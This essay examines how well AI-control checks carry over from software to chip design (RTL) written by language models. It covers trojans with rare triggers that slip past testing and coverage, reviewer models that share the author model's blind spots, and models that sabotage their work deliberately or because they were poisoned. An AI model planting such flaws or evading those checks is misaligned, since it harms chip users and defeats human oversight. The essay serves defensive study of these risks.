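| 28 nm | Over $1 million |
| 7 nm | Over $10 million |
| 3 nm | Approaching $40 million |

Wong and colleagues also estimate that an advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars and that the first chips usually arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out. A small controller made with older technology is therefore much cheaper to correct than a new AI accelerator.

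Some repairs don't need a full set of new masks. Layout teams include unused spare cells, and engineers can fix a small logic error by changing how these cells are connected, which requires new masks only for the lowest layer of wiring. Disconnecting a trojan's payload might be a repair of this kind. New firmware can work around some faults, even in chips already sold, but it is less likely to help if the trojan is in a circuit that every program uses.

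Siemens EDA's 2026 survey shows that respins are common, but its figures need some care. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if companies worry about failed chips. An outside firm, Wilson Research Group, carries out the survey, but Siemens designed the questions and analysed the answers for the 2024 edition, according to Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). The 5% rate of first-silicon success comes from the 320 participants who worked on chips with fixed logic, so it represents about 16 people if all of them answered. Participation was especially strong from projects on processors and AI accelerators, so simpler chips may do better.

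The fall from 14.4% in 2024 is more reliable than the longer trend. Siemens's verification chief told Semiconductor Engineering that the rate had historically been around 30% and was 24% in the survey before 2024. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the company changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so some of the drop from 24% to 14.4% may come from asking different people.

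A respin is also less of a problem when its cost is already in the budget. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Intel wants to stop planning for respins. According to SemiWiki, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, now expects the first version of a chip to go into production.

A company can remove a trojan in a planned respin at little extra cost if someone has found it. Engineers often find accidental bugs by running ordinary software on the first chips. A trojan with a rare trigger doesn't disturb ordinary software, so it could remain through all four respins.

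Because repairs cost so much, a company may want to accept more false alarms for RTL than for software. In the earlier example of a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate, engineers spent 20 hours clearing alarms on each clean chip. At an assumed $150 an hour, this work costs $3,000 per chip. If a respin costs $40 million in masks, the review pays for itself by preventing one respin in about 13,000 chips. If the same flaw in a program cost $40,000 to fix, the review would have to prevent one repair in 13 programs. These figures leave out the harm a backdoor does before anyone finds it, which could far exceed the repair cost. But they show that a detection rate measured at a threshold suited to software may not be the relevant one for RTL.

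### Who reads the suspect code

A checker's alarms are useful only if someone competent can investigate them. Wong and colleagues report that a third of the American semiconductor workforce is over 55 and that companies can't hire verification engineers fast enough. They estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the work per engineer grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. A Cadence director told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough people for that many tape-outs.

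Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell tools for automating the work. Cadence sells them, and so does Siemens, the source of some of Wong and colleagues' material on the shortage. The shortage may well be real, but none of these figures compares chip engineers with software reviewers, so they can't show which field has the worse shortage.

They also don't show how many people could recognise a trojan. Verification engineers look for departures from a specification. Most have probably never seen a trojan outside a training exercise, since Krieg knew of no reported real attack as of 2023.

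Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites an estimate by the consultancy IBS that verifying a single 2 nm chip costs $154 million. Twenty hours of extra review would add very little to that budget, but it could be much harder to find an engineer who knows the suspect module and has 20 free hours just before tape-out.

The engineer may then ask a language model for help. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey used AI (including older kinds of machine learning) in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. One of the leading uses was debugging and finding the causes of failures, which is much like working out why a checker flagged a module. If the engineer's model tends to overlook the same things as the model that wrote the code,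 their review will be less independent than it looks.

### Sabotage on request and sabotage unasked

Researchers have not established, for either software or hardware, that a model that sabotages its work when told to resembles one that does so on its own.

Detection rates for requested trojans could be too high or too low for unrequested ones. A model that deceives its user may be more likely to disguise the flaw than one following an order. But a poisoned model may repeat one pattern from its training data, which would be easy to recognise once somebody had seen it.

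RTL is well suited to studying this question because experimenters can determine exactly which answers are faulty. Researchers could request the same small block 10,000 times while varying circumstances such as the stated customer or purpose. If the specification fixes the block's behaviour on every clock cycle, they can check each answer for equivalence with a trusted reference. They don't have to guess which input exposes a flaw, as software testers usually would.

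If some of the 10,000 answers differed from the reference, the researchers could check whether the flaws cluster in particular circumstances. If all of them matched, the 3/N bound from random testing would put the rate of detectable flaws for such requests below about 3 in 10,000.

### Where hardware is easier to check

Chip teams use formal proof much more routinely than most software teams. Wong and colleagues describe formal proof and simulation as the two main ways to verify a design. Formal proof works especially well for control logic, communication protocols and security rules, such as one that reserves a register for privileged software. Because proof tools scale poorly to large designs, engineers apply them to selected blocks and rely on simulation for the whole chip.

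Chip teams spend up to 70% of total project effort on verification before release, according to Wong and colleagues. They measure whether their tests have executed every line, taken every branch and switched every signal between 0 and 1. A planted branch that no test reaches will show up as a gap in coverage, and someone then has to write a test for it or approve an exception.

This only works if people take the exceptions seriously. Wong and colleagues write that the last 10% of the test targets can take weeks, so a tired team will be tempted to excuse targets it can't easily reach. A reviewer looking for sabotage should read the list of exceptions early. Even tests with full coverage can miss a rare trigger.

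Hardware modules also have fixed interfaces. The counter in the first section can affect the rest of the chip's logic only through `value`. Unlike many software functions, it can't open a file, contact a server or download more code. An engineer can therefore list every connection through which a module could leak data or cause harm, although it could also do so through physical side effects such as power consumption.

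Checking modules one by one still isn't enough. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail even when its blocks are correct, its formal properties pass and its software starts in emulation. The failures come from interactions between hardware, firmware, power management and other parts that different teams checked separately. The warning concerns accidental faults, but a deliberate flaw could also depend on two blocks that each look harmless.

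### One block delivered two ways

Much depends on what the model receives, as the example of a serial transmitter shows. This small communication block takes a byte and sends it over a single wire. When its `send` input comes on, it copies the byte and sends ten bits: a start bit, the eight data bits and a stop bit. Each bit lasts 16 clock ticks, so sending one byte takes 160 ticks.

The transmitter needs about 17 bits of memory: eight for the byte, eight for counting bits and ticks, and one to record that it is busy, giving 131,072 possible states. It also has ten input bits, including `send` and a reset, so there are about 134 million combinations of state and input. A formal tool can check all of them.

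Suppose first that the company has a trusted transmitter and asks a model to add an optional parity bit, which lets the receiver detect some transmission errors. A new input, `parity_on`, enables the parity bit. An engineer can hold this input at zero and run an equivalence check against the original. A pass proves that, with parity off, the new design behaves the same as the original for every sequence of inputs.

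The engineer needs two more proofs. With parity on, the block should send eleven bits, and the engineer has to specify those bits and prove that the block sends them correctly for all 256 possible bytes. The second proof covers another case the equivalence check leaves out, in which someone turns parity on and later turns it off again. It shows that any byte sent with parity off looks the same on the wire as in the original, whatever the block did earlier.

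Suppose that the company has no transmitter and gives the model a page of prose instead. The model might write the same RTL, but there is no original to compare it with, so the engineer has to state the whole behaviour: the wire stays at 1 while the block is idle, each accepted byte produces the right bits, and the block is busy for the right number of ticks. The block is small enough for a tool to prove all this for any number of ticks. Checking against the engineer's statements is then nearly as good as comparing with a trusted original.

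Checks against a specification can catch flaws only in behaviour that the engineer thought to specify. The specification may leave out what should happen if `send` comes on while the block is busy. The model could then write a block that ignores the new byte, stores it for later or abandons the old one, and any of these would satisfy the specification. The trusted original already defined this behaviour, so the equivalence check would have reported any change.

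| Check | Edit to a trusted original | New block from a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence with the original | Covers all the old behaviour with parity off | Impossible |
| Reading the code | The changed lines | The whole block |
| Simulation | The old tests, plus new ones for parity | New tests based on the specification |
| Proof of stated properties | Needed for parity and for switching it on and off | Needed for everything |
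| Review by a language model | Can compare two versions | Can compare the code only with the specification |
| Equivalence between RTL and netlist | Works | Works |

The lack of an original design to compare against matters more with a larger block. A 256-byte buffer adds 2,048 bits of memory, which may make a full proof run out of time. A proof limited to the first 1,000 ticks covers only six complete bytes, so it would miss a trojan that waits for a particular sequence of seven. Random tests would almost certainly miss it too. If the block were an edited version of an existing design, an equivalence check against the original would probably still find the trojan, because the check doesn't have to replay the sequence.

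Software reviewers also find a small edit easier to check than a new program, but they rarely have a proof that the rest of the program is unchanged. The difference in difficulty between checking edits and checking new code is therefore probably larger in hardware. A software result that combines the two tasks could underestimate how well a chip team can check edits and overestimate how well it can check new blocks.

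### Verdicts on the assumptions

"Weaker" in this table means that the assumption holds less well for hardware than for software.

| Assumption | In hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can run and test the code | Weaker for whole chips, stronger for small modules | One second of a 2 GHz chip takes about 11 hours to simulate, by the speeds that Wong and colleagues give; formal tools can cover some small modules completely |
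| The checker knows the language as well as the author | Unknown | Public hardware code is scarce, according to Ghimire and colleagues, but no study seems to compare the same reviewer on matched software and RTL |
| The customer uses what the checker examined | Weaker | Synthesis, test circuits, layout and manufacture come later; equivalence checks cover much of the logic but not test mode or physical effects |
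| Someone can repair a missed flaw | Weaker | Nobody can change the gates in a sold chip, and a full mask set can approach $40 million at 3 nm, according to SemiAnalysis |
| A competent person can take over suspect work | Probably weaker | Reports of a shortage of engineers come largely from companies that sell automation, and none compares the two fields |
| Sabotage on request resembles sabotage unasked | Unknown | Neither field has established this; GHOST and CITADEL tested only requested trojans |
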